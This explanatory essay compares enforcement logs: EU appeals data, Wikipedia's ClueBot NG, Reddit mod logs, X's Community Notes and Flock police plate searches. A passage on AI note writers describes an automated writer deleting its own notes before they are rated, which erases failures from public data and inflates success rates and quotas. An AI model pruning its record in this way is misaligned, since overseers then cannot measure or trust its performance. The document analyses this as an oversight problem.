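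The two published figures measure different things. The 74 percent covers several platforms and includes complaints that a platform left harmful content up. More than 1,000 of the cases concerned potential scams that platforms had not removed, and reviewers found a violation in 86 percent of them, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026). In the centre's previous report, which overlaps with this one by six months, more than 70 percent of the reviewed decisions concerned content left up. The 74 percent therefore probably reflects violations that platforms missed more than it reflects false positives.

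That previous report allows a fairer comparison. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 83 of TikTok's removals and overturned 41, or 49 percent. For this to be consistent with a precision of 97.6 percent, people whose content was wrongly removed would have to be about 40 times as likely to appeal as people whose content was correctly removed. A ratio of 40 is more plausible than 125, but the sample is small, and the centre could review only cases for which it had the content.

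### Who pays for a dispute

Critics argue that the dispute bodies' funding rewards them for handling as many cases as possible. All of them are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Users can choose which body to use, so one that charged them would lose cases to its competitors. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of five euros but never collected it, and Hungary's regulator cut the local body's fee from about ten euros to zero in March 2026.

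Sullivan and colleagues point out that the main experiment in favour of outside appeals used different rules from those in the final DSA. In 2018 and 2019 Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Providers made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outside body, but the body's rulings were binding, and users paid a substantial fee that was refunded only if they won. The final DSA made rulings non-binding and allowed at most a nominal fee, so the experiment is weak evidence for the DSA's appeals system.

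The claim that the present fees have lowered quality has less support. Sullivan and colleagues themselves call for empirical research, and their organisation runs a working group of platforms, which pay these fees. The overturn rate rose from 59 to 74 percent as the number of disputes grew, whereas it should have fallen if free appeals had brought in many baseless complaints. A larger share of scam cases could explain part of the rise. A fee for appealing would probably raise the rate further by discouraging people with weak cases, but it would not improve the platforms' moderation and would also deter some people with strong cases.

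### Banned users without a shared record

People who appeal account bans can't see one another's cases, and the reviewers often can't see the material behind the ban. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its most common kind of dispute. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests. Over 4,600 of the eligible requests concerned Facebook and Instagram, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Sometimes platforms sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The centre has since noted some improvement at Meta.

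Camille Hanson runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March 2026 Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta told her that it would delete everything and that she could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) takes this case from the New York Times, along with that of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation. Hackers had seized Rodney's accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

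Meta replied that its older tools, not its new AI, had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. Outsiders cannot check this because the public entries have no field for the software version.

More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Petitions and press reports can't establish how many bans were wrong, since people who were rightly banned can sign too. When Appeals Centre Europe saw the content behind a suspension, it sided with the user in only 35 percent of cases. But that figure rests on fewer than 150 decisions, and the platforms determined which cases were included by whether they supplied the content. If they were more willing to supply it when they had a strong case, 35 percent underestimates the share of suspensions that were wrong.

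On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's promises to improve its appeals binding. Within four months, Meta must let users explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). This could help someone like Rodney prove who she is. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, wants Meta to disclose who will examine the files and how much of that work it will automate.

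Her group has had to build its own record of the problem. According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the group documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Meta should have filed a public entry for most of the EU bans among them, but a banned user can't easily tell which of millions of similar entries is hers. If Meta's notice to each user included the matching entry's number, the group could look up those cases together and see whether they clustered on particular dates or under one keyword.

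## Open moderation logs where anyone can see what was acted on

Anyone can open a Wikipedia article's history and read what the site's software removed. Some Reddit communities and X's Community Notes programme also publish logs with entries that lead to the material itself, so a stranger can judge a decision without asking the enforcer for a copy. Most of these decisions do less damage than the photographer's suspension. Any editor can restore a reverted Wikipedia edit, and a community note adds context beneath a post without removing it.

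### A vandalism bot with a chosen error rate

A Wikipedia article's history lists every edit with its author, its time and usually a short summary, and readers can compare any two versions. Reverting (undoing) an edit adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. Administrators can hide individual versions, such as one that contains somebody's home address.

On English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG has reverted vandalism since 2010, often within seconds. It learned from edits that volunteers had labeled as vandalism or constructive work. For each new edit, the program uses the added words and word pairs to estimate how likely the edit is to be vandalism. A neural network combines this estimate with other measurements, such as the share of capital letters, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The bot reverts edits that score above a threshold, unless the editor has a long, clean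 record. It also normally reverts the same person on the same page only once, so that people can overrule it.

To set the threshold, the bot's operators first choose a false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits they are willing to have the bot revert by mistake. They then run the network on edits it did not train on, and place the threshold where the bot would revert no more than that share of the good ones. According to the bot's documentation on Wikipedia, it catches about 40 percent of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and caught about 55 percent at an older setting of 0.25 percent.

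As with fraud, the rarity of vandalism lowers the software's precision. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism:

| False-positive rate | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 95 | 95.5% |
| 0.25% | 2,750 | 238 | 92.0% |

Precision falls only slightly at the looser setting, but the bot makes 893 more reverts, and 143 of those, about one in six, are mistakes.

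The summary of each revert links to a form for reporting a false positive. Almost anyone who disagrees with a revert can also restore the edit at once, without waiting for a reply. The EU's database and Lumen don't let people directly correct the errors they notice. But someone still has to notice the error, and a newcomer whose first edit disappears may leave.

Wikipedia publishes the edits that ClueBot NG left alone as well as those it reverted, so outsiders can study the vandalism it missed. In 2013 Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used the public history to examine four periods in 2011 when the bot was offline. A log of only the bot's actions would have been blank for those weeks, but from the full history they found that other editors eventually reverted the damage, although reverts took almost twice as long as when the bot was running.

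### Bots that seemed to be fighting

Open logs are also easy to misread. In 2017 Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues published *Even good bots fight*, a study of reverts between bots in thirteen language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times. The study described some fights between bots as lasting for years, and newspapers wrote about bot wars.

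Later that year, Geiger and Halfaker used the same kind of public records to examine what the bots had changed and the reasons given in their edit summaries. The great majority of the apparent conflict was routine maintenance.

Redirects can make bots appear to be in conflict when they aren't. Suppose the title "NYC" forwards readers to "New York City". An editor renames the article "City of New York", and a bot updates the forwarding page to match. A month later another editor restores the old name, and a second bot updates the forwarding page again. The page is now identical to its earlier version, so a program that looks for restored versions counts this as one bot reverting another, even though both bots did what their operators wanted. Geiger and Halfaker found real conflicts between bots, but they were rare.

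The first study's mistake was in treating a revert as a sign of disagreement, not in its counts. That assumption is often reasonable for people but usually wrong for maintenance bots. Readers of enforcement logs could make the same mistake with reversals, since a platform may lift a suspension because it was an error or because it was due to end that day. Geiger and Halfaker could tell which bot reverts were disagreements because Wikipedia keeps the text of each version and the stated reason for each edit.

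### Reddit communities that opened their logs

Each community on Reddit, known as a subreddit, has a log of its moderators' actions that normally only the moderators can read. The moderators can make the log public by inviting an account named publicmodlogs to become a moderator. The account then posts the entries automatically.

In 2020 Prerna Juneja, Deepika Rama Subramanian and Tanushree Mitra published a study of more than half a million removals in the open logs of 204 subreddits. AutoModerator, Reddit's standard moderation bot, made many of them. It removed newcomers' posts for having too little "karma", the points users earn from others' votes, and comments containing words on a list. The subreddits' written rules did not mention these practices, and the bot did not notify the users. The researchers could find these hidden rules because they had the removed text. They also interviewed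 13 moderators, who disagreed about how transparent moderation should be.

Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, collected 36,514 moderation log entries from 340 subreddits, covering three months of 2019. Each entry gave the time, the action, the moderator's name, the user's name and the content. Bots took 24 percent of the actions but made 46 percent of the removals. Another 24 percent of the entries recorded a moderator approving a post or comment. These approvals let a reader compare what moderators removed with what they reviewed and kept. The EU's database has no equivalent entries.

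The researchers mainly wanted to know whether moderators treat throwaway accounts, which people create for a single sensitive post, differently from ordinary ones. The odds of removal were 72 percent higher for throwaway accounts. To see whether this was fair, the researchers judged 48 removed items from throwaway accounts, 48 removed items from ordinary accounts and 96 items that had stayed up. They agreed with the moderators' decisions on all 192.

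Even in a random sample, finding no errors in 96 removals would be compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent. The absence of any errors is also a little suspicious. One researcher did most of the judging, group by group, and so knew what the moderators had decided. One removed comment read, in full, "White people problems", and whether that deserved removal depends heavily on the subreddit.

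The moderators who opened their logs are probably not typical either. Half of the 340 subreddits had only one or two people online at a time on average. One of the others was r/WatchRedditDie, a community for complaints about censorship on Reddit, whose moderators had a reason to show that they censored little. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a voluntary scheme about the moderators least willing to join it. Guo and Caine also point out that moderators may behave differently when they know outsiders can read their log.

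A fully open log can undo some of the good a removal did. If a moderator deletes a comment containing a stranger's phone number, the log may keep the number public. The target of a deleted insult and the people who enjoyed it can find it again there. An angry user can also see which volunteer banned them, and the 2019 sample contained 902 bans. Guo and Caine replaced account names with labels in their own data, but the original entries were already public. An explanation posted under a removed item, as in the studies by Jhaver and colleagues, gives the reason without collecting all of a community's removed material in one place.

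### How Community Notes chooses what to show

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes, usually with links to sources, about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and software uses the ratings to determine whether the note is shown to the public. The programme began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

A note is much milder than a removal, since the post stays up and its author keeps the account. Even so, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. A mistaken note is also a false claim that a named person has misled readers.

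A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites evidence that contributors tended to rate notes by people who shared their politics as helpful. X's scoring code therefore looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. At its core, it predicts each rating with this formula:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

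Here μ is the average rating, and iᵤ measures how generous a rater is. The code estimates the rater's position fᵤ and the note's position fₙ from patterns in the ratings, and the raters' positions correspond closely to political left and right. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the note's appeal that neither politics nor generosity explains. X shows a note if this score is high enough.

Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.5 for everyone. Right-leaning raters have position +1 and left-leaning raters −1. Of the people who rate note A, 80 percent lean right and all like it, while the rest lean left and all dislike it. The formula fits these ratings perfectly if the note's position is 0.5 and its score is 0. Note B is liked by 75 percent of the raters on each side, which gives it a position of 0 and a score of 0.25. B therefore scores higher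 than A, although 80 percent of A's raters liked it and only 75 percent of B's did.

X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code for Community Notes, with pseudonyms in place of contributors' names. An outsider can rerun the scoring and check whether X showed the notes that qualified under its own rules.

The data also shows that the verdicts are unstable. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024. X displayed 10 percent of them, and 30 percent of those later disappeared. As with the Wikipedia bots, a reversal doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, since later raters may have seen better evidence.

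Some reversals look like the result of organised pressure. *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors*, published in the journalism magazine CJR, describes a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note became visible within about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day it had lost its visible status. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the reversal, but outsiders can use the public record of ratings and status changes to investigate.

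### AI writers

On 2 September 2025 X admitted the first AI note writer. Anyone can apply to run one. An interface supplies the writer with posts on which users have asked for a note or shown other signs of doubt. A new writer must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. For example, at least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a classifier for abuse. Human volunteers then rate its notes like any others, and the notes are labeled as AI-written.

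AI writers soon produced a large share of the notes the public sees. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. They report that their team's own AI system, the Community Writer, used several accounts to produce 52 percent of visible notes between 2 and 29 June. By September, the daily number of visible notes was 86 percent higher than before AI writers arrived.

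The June count excludes collaborative notes, a pilot feature. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how a language model drafts these notes when someone flags a post, and how contributors then rate the drafts.

X's staff now run the system that writes about half of the visible notes, in a programme meant to leave fact-checking to users. Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer uses only the public interface, that its code is public and that human raters still decide what appears. This is true, but the team also trained one of the system's models on what raters had previously found helpful, so a high rating partly measures how well the model learned raters' tastes. Readers would need to check the notes against their sources to learn how often the notes are right.

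Outsiders found errors in X's AI-written notes soon after the launch. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a case from October 2025, when an MSNBC clip showed a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly saying that the video was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted. The bot eventually acknowledged its error. The magazine's researchers found other false drafts, including one saying that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and raters rejected those too. Access to drafts helped outsiders find the errors, but it also let one of them spread without raters' approval.

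### Two evaluations that disagree

Researchers used the public data to compare AI notes with human ones and got opposite results.

| | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, compared all 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers with all the human notes from the same seven months. The comparison favours the AI writers because they can write only about posts that users have already flagged in some way, whereas people can write about any post, including ones so obscure that nobody will rate the note.

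*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), first released in April and later revised, is a field test of an AI note writer that the pair built. It compares 1,614 published AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Using the same posts means neither group can benefit from choosing better ones, but it puts the AI notes at a disadvantage in timing, because people had written first on 66 percent of the posts with both kinds of note. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

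The researchers dealt with this by studying the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, so the advantage was much less bipartisan than the headline result of better ratings across the political spectrum suggests. The researchers also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes again scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in the share of notes that would have been shown was not statistically significant.

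The test is independent in that the two researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and used public data, but they were evaluating their own software and had previously written a paper with members of X's team. Others can at least repeat the work, because the ratings and the AI writer's code are public.

Both evaluations found that raters were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human one, often because the software had corrected a joke. In one of R Street Institute's examples, an AI writer accurately traced the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a pop-culture joke. Such notes are the closest thing here to false positives, and fact-checking would not catch them.

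### Deleted notes and measured success

Any contributor can delete a note, and AI writers can do so through X's *Community Notes* interface for developers. The Community Writer does this automatically. Once a note has three ratings, a model checks every 60 seconds whether the note is likely to succeed. The model needs very high confidence to delete a note with three or four ratings, and less if the note has five or more. Miller and colleagues present this as a way to save volunteers' time, and the Community Writer does use only 22 percent of all ratings, but deleting notes also affects what outsiders can measure.

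Birdwatch's *Download Data*, an early guide to the public files, explains that a deleted note and its ratings disappear from later releases. If the system had scored the note, a separate file of status histories keeps its number, creation time, pseudonymous author and past statuses, but not its text. The files also leave out notes less than 48 hours old, so a note that its writer deletes within two days never appears in the main file, and saving a copy of the data every day wouldn't help.

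Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 notes. In the second column of figures it has deleted 400 of them early, all of which would have failed anyway:

| | No deletions | 400 early deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 100 |
| Rated not helpful | 50 | 10 |
| Undecided | 850 | 490 |
| Notes left in the main file | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share shown | 10% | 17% |
| Share shown among notes with a verdict | 67% | 91% |

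Both success rates are higher in the second case, although the writer is no better at writing notes and the public sees the same 100 notes. These numbers are invented, but R Street Institute prefers the measure in the last row as a sign of quality. By that measure, AI notes succeeded 88.8 percent of the time and human notes 68.5 percent. Every AI note in its data contained at least one link, which suggests that the data left out deleted notes, since their text is gone. Some of the gap could therefore come from deletions, although people delete notes too. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the gap deletions explain.

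Miller and colleagues avoid the problem in their evaluation by counting a deleted note as a low-quality result, like a note rated unhelpful. They also report that the Community Writer got a visible note on 7.9 to 10.5 percent of the posts from its main feeds on which it submitted notes. That is far below the 18.0 percent for AI notes in the R Street Institute's data. The periods and the writers differ, so deletion may explain little of the difference, but the lower figure covers everything the system submitted.

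Deletion can also earn a writer a larger quota. X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (shown − rated not helpful) / all notes submitted

A deleted note still counts in the denominator of a writer's hit rate, so the writer can't completely erase a failure, but the note no longer counts as a rejection in the numerator. If 12 of a writer's last 100 notes are shown and 8 are rejected, its hit rate is 4 percent, which allows about 12 notes a day. If it had deleted six of those eight before raters rejected them, its hit rate would be 10 percent and its limit would be 50 notes a day.

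A researcher can correct much of this by finding note numbers that appear in the status histories but not in the main file, and adding them back to the totals. This corrects the success rate but doesn't recover the text of the deleted notes. If Zesty Walnut Grackle had deleted its note about the Boston protest within two days, the released data would never have contained the false claim, and outsiders would have had only the screenshots.

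## Police searches of licence-plate cameras: what released logs exposed and how they were then cut back

Flock Safety, a company based in Atlanta, has more than 120,000 cameras beside American roads. Its image-recognition software reads the licence plates of passing cars, and police officers can search the resulting database to see where a car has been. Officers choose which cars to look up, so the log of their searches is evidence about how logs work but not about how well AI makes decisions. The comparison is useful because a driver, unlike the suspended photographer, normally never learns that police looked up their car.

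### What an entry contains

To run a search, an officer needs a reason and either a plate number or a description of the car, but not a warrant. The table shows a search by the Houston police, taken from van Pelt's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (2025). Van Pelt publishes Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs and lets anyone enter a plate to see who looked it up. The last column shows what Flock did to each field in December 2025 in the logs that agencies receive about one another's searches.

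| Field | Example | After December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's name | Redacted | Removed |
| Agency | Houston TX PD | Kept |
| Camera networks searched | 5,888 | Kept |
| Period covered | 27 September to 4 October 2024 | Kept |
| Licence plate | Redacted | Removed |
| Reason | "INV" | Free text removed |
| Case number | Blank | Kept |
| Filters, such as the car's appearance | Blank | Removed |
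| Time of search | 4 October 2024, 05:00 UTC | Kept |

Flock keeps a log of each agency's own searches and a network log that shows the agency which outsiders have searched its cameras. About three-quarters of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union), so a nationwide search appears in the network logs of thousands of agencies. If a police department refuses to release its log, a resident can ask an agency in another state for its record of the department's searches.

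A small Indiana town admitted that its police had an alert on the car of Bob Sklar, an outspoken critic of its government, but wouldn't say who had set it. He found 63 searches for his plate on Have I Been Flocked, and reporters confirmed dozens of them from the logs of agencies in other states, according to WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands*. The police agencies replied that the searches were legitimate, and the sheriff's office cited officer safety during traffic stops. Readers can't tell from the log whether that is true, because one recurring reason given for the searches was just "Locate".

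Somebody had to file a records request to get these logs, and the agency could refuse, so they weren't quite public action logs. Once a log was on van Pelt's site, though, anyone could use it.

### What officers wrote in the reason field

EFF used records requests to obtain more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies had logged between December 2024 and October 2025, then looked for telling words in the reason field. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving "protest" as the only reason. Nineteen agencies had run searches corresponding to the "No Kings" marches of June and October 2025. A sheriff's office in Washington state entered "no kings" as the reason and searched 95 networks for vehicles matching "work van", "bus" or "box truck".

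Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes. EFF itself cites an Arizona officer who entered "no kings rock threat" and police in Wichita, Kansas, who were following up a tip that someone planned to harm protesters. But for most of the searches, the officer didn't mention an offence.

The logs also showed that more than 80 agencies had searched using terms such as "roma traveler", or slurs for Romani people, often without naming a suspected crime, according to EFF's review of 2025. In Texas, a Johnson County official twice searched with the note "had an abortion, search for female", and the second search reached 83,345 cameras. Police described this as a missing-person case, but documents EFF later obtained showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and consulted prosecutors about possible charges.

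A random sample would almost certainly have missed all of this. Even if the 12 million entries included 1,000 searches about protests, a sample of 400 would have had only about a 3 percent chance of containing one. EFF found such searches because it had every entry and could search the text.

Correction here means disciplining an officer, changing a rule or ending a contract, because nobody can undo a search the way a platform can restore an account. Two members of Congress opened an investigation into Flock, and Illinois began an audit after EFF showed that federal border officers had searched the state's data. Austin, Evanston and Eugene cancelled their contracts or let them lapse after campaigns that drew on EFF's research.

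The method works only when officers write something informative. EFF found vague words such as "investigation" or "suspect" in about 20 percent of entries. The Wisconsin Examiner reported that in a separate set of 11.4 million searches, about 1.65 million (14.5 percent) gave only the word "investigation" and 22,743 gave only dots. When the newspaper asked about a Waukesha officer who had entered a single full stop nearly 400 times, the department replied that it had since given him extra training.

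Exposure may also make later logs less informative, because officers learn to type "investigation" instead of a more revealing word such as "immigration". The ACLU points out that nobody would have heard of the Texas search if the official had left out one word. It also quotes a text message from an officer on a federal task force who complained of losing access to Flock, apparently because somebody had typed "immigration" into the search form and drawn attention to the account.

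### Stalking in Joplin and Milwaukee

In September 2025 some residents of Joplin, Missouri, learned that their police used Flock cameras. They found the department's searches on Have I Been Flocked and in records released in Washington state, then counted how often each plate appeared. KSMU's *Joplin residents investigating city's use of Flock Cameras* (2026) tentatively confirmed their findings. One officer had made almost a quarter of the department's searches that year. He had looked up two plates 542 times in total, often several times a day and late at night, according to Arkansas GRITA's *Police investigation finds Joplin officer improperly used surveillance tool*.

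The residents asked the police for records, first in general terms and then naming the officer and the plates. The department says it learned of a possible violation in December. On 10 January 2026, the day after the residents published their findings, it announced that it had fired the officer and asked the state highway patrol to investigate. The residents believe their requests prompted the inquiry. The department didn't answer reporters' questions about this, but the order of events is consistent with the residents' account. No criminal charge appears to have followed.

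The link is clearer in Milwaukee, because it is described in the criminal complaint against the police officer Josue Ayala, which Van Pelt quotes in *Who Watches the Watchers?* One victim entered a plate on Have I Been Flocked and saw that Ayala had looked it up many times. An internal audit covering two months of 2025 then found that he had searched for that plate 55 times and for a second one 124 times. He gave the reason "investigation" every time.

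The plates belonged to a woman Ayala had dated and to a man she had also been involved with. One of the two victims was a fellow Milwaukee officer, according to TMJ4's *Former Milwaukee officer pleads guilty to misdemeanor for stalking ex-girlfriend*, and judging by the numbers in the complaint, he seems to have been the one who checked the website. The person who caught Ayala was therefore probably not an outsider, but he learned of the searches from the public site, and court documents show that the department did not know about them until the victims came forward.

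Ayala resigned and pleaded guilty in June 2026 to attempted misconduct in public office, a misdemeanour. The offence carried up to nine months in jail and a $10,000 fine (FOX6, *Flock search misuse, former Milwaukee police officer pleads guilty*, 2026). On 15 July a judge gave him a year's probation and a $500 fine (Spencer, *Former Milwaukee police officer sentenced for misusing Flock camera system*, 2026). The department also took away most officers' access to the database.

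Before the sentencing, prosecutors also charged one of the internal-affairs detectives who investigated Ayala. They allege that he had earlier searched for two people 20 times, entering "test" and "training" as his reasons, according to NBC26's *Milwaukee detective charged with misusing police Flock camera system*. He has pleaded not guilty. The department didn't discover these searches itself either.

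EFF's findings depended on officers being candid about their reasons. The discoveries in Joplin and Milwaukee relied on seeing that one officer had repeatedly searched for the same plate, which an officer can't disguise by writing "investigation" as the reason.

### How often outsiders made the discovery

Joplin and Milwaukee are unusual among known cases. InvestigateTV counted more than 70 cases of alleged Flock misuse, and agencies credited internal audits with uncovering most of them. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), kept by the Institute for Justice, a US law firm that is suing over such cameras, also attributes many discoveries to internal audits. It listed 197 incidents by September, though that total also includes wrongful stops.

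Outsiders can play a part in cases labelled "internal audit". In Itasca, Illinois, the police fired an officer after a news organisation requested records about misuse. Many of the listed audits took place in the summer of 2026, when newspapers were covering officers who had used Flock to stalk women and the company was promoting a new audit tool. Some chiefs may have checked for misuse only because they expected someone else to.

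Internal checks are weakest when the suspect runs the department. Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend Marci Bakely and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He had told Bakely he had looked only once. When she asked for a restraining order in August 2025, a judge refused for lack of evidence. State agents arrested Steffman that November on charges including stalking, and he died before trial. The public log eventually showed Bakely the scale of the searches, but she couldn't see it while they were happening.

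### The names and plates disappear

In December 2025, Flock removed officers' names, plates, vehicle descriptions and free-text reasons from network logs. Van Pelt quotes the company's email announcing the change, and a police agency's reply to a records request dates it to 11 December. WDRB places the change in the summer of 2026, which these documents contradict. Colwell writes in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* that, also in December 2025, officers had to start choosing an offence type from a menu.

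Flock told reporters that activists had used released logs to identify undercover officers by name, and had published the officers' contact details and information about active investigations. Nearly 200 police leaders had complained. The company also notes that the agency whose officer ran the search still has the full log entry.

That leaves the full record with the agency that has the most reason to hide misconduct. A police department that shares its cameras can no longer see which outside officers search them, or for whom. Joplin's residents couldn't use network logs from Washington to repeat their count today.

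The change also weakened a cross-check. Have I Been Flocked computes a fingerprint from the exact text of each entry, so it could recognise the same nationwide search in several agencies' logs. If the search was missing from one agency's log, either the search hadn't been nationwide or that log was incomplete. But removing words from an entry changes its fingerprint, so the entry no longer matches the full version.

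Flock had promoted its logs as permanent, and in 2026 a spokesperson was still telling The Marshall Project that nobody can change them afterwards (*The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance*). That may be true of the original records, but it doesn't help readers if the company can decide which columns they receive.

Outsiders can still find misconduct where the law requires an agency to release its own log. In August 2026, a USA Today reporter told the police in Sarasota, Florida, that one of their officers had searched for a single vehicle about 335 times, 121 of them on one day in June. The department put the officer on leave the next day, then arrested and fired him (Southworth, 2026, *Sarasota Police Officer Arrested For Misuse of Controversial Surveillance System*). A month later, police arrested a deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, after reporters noticed unusual patterns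 in that department's data.

### Whether to publish the plates

Van Pelt argues that the Joplin and Milwaukee discoveries would have been impossible without plate-level data, and the way both cases unfolded supports this. He adds that the log contains only what officers typed into a search box, not where the car went. He also finds the police position contradictory, because plates too sensitive to publish would also be too sensitive to photograph by the million without a warrant. The site replaces each plate with a code number, but anyone who already knows a plate can enter it.

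The ACLU objects that abusive partners, stalkers, business rivals or nosy neighbours could use released licence-plate data to learn about other people's lives. It blames the agencies that released the plates and says the website has every right to publish them. Its model law would exempt plates from open-records requests, keep logs of how officers use the system public, and let people request data about their own cars. Everyone who shares a car would have to agree to such a request, so that a violent partner couldn't use it to track somebody.

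EFF takes a similar position. It would release the officer's stated purpose and search terms but withhold plate numbers, because many people don't want it known that the police are investigating them. A log entry can damage an innocent driver's reputation even if it contains no location. A guilty driver could also look up his own plate and learn that the police are after him, which is presumably part of what Flock means by protecting active investigations.

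Free-text fields can also expose personal details. Van Pelt found that someone had pasted a whole report of a fatal hit-and-run into the case-number field, including the defendant's name and date of birth. His site shortened the entry and hid part of it, but the agency had released it in full.

The ACLU doesn't cite a driver who was harmed through the website, though such harm would be hard to trace. The benefit is better documented and includes a conviction. But the rule that the ACLU and EFF prefer would still have allowed EFF's discoveries about protests and abortion, which relied on the reasons logged for searches, not the plate numbers. It would have prevented the count in Joplin unless the log had some other way to link repeated searches of one car.

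Requests for one's own data wouldn't fully replace the website. Van Pelt points out that about 6,000 agencies hold the records, and a driver can't know which to ask. Bakely didn't feel safe asking the department that her former boyfriend ran. A single place outside the police to send requests could solve both problems, but Flock hasn't offered one.

EFF also opposes laws that close these records entirely, and lists seven states that have passed or are considering them. Washington, the source of the records that exposed the Joplin officer, now exempts data "collected by" the cameras. That wording might not cover a log of what officers typed, but agencies could cite it to refuse to release one.

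### Software that locks officers out

In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, software that scans officers' searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or searches outside working hours. By August, only about a third of its customers had switched it on. On 13 August the company announced that every police customer must use it by the end of the year, as its chief executive explains in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Officers will also have to enter a case code for each search except in emergencies, and the system will flag emergency searches for review.

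The software will suspend an officer's access when the officer's behaviour looks abnormal enough, until an administrator has reviewed it. Flock's auditor is therefore an automated enforcer itself, and police officers are in the photographer's position. *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the lock-out as still under consideration, but Langley's announcement presents it as decided.

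In Savannah, Georgia, the police fired six employees after Flock's tool flagged their searches, according to Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. In St. Charles County, Missouri, the police chief learned of a civilian employee's abnormal searches two days after Flock's staff told him about the tool, and the department then stopped using the cameras, as KCUR's *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (2026) reports.

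But Sarasota's police say they had used Audit Assistance since its launch, and they still learned of the 335 searches from a reporter. Either the software missed an officer who searched for one car 121 times in a day, or nobody acted on its warning. The ACLU argues in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* that the arrests don't show how well the tool works, because nobody knows whether it catches 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent.

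The false positive rate is also unknown. A detective looking for a kidnapped child might search for one plate all night, as a stalker might. Flock has about 140,000 active users. If 1 percent of them misused the system and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would lock out almost 1,400 honest officers. The company won't disclose its criteria because, it says, officers could then evade them. Its announcement mentions no public record of the lock-outs.

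Case codes could help an auditor who can open the case file and check whether the plate belongs there. Southworth found it unclear whether Flock will check the codes against an agency's records, and officers have filled compulsory fields with nonsense before. Officers at one Oregon department gave "hehehe" as the reason for 20 searches. A reader outside the police can learn almost nothing from even a genuine case number without the file.

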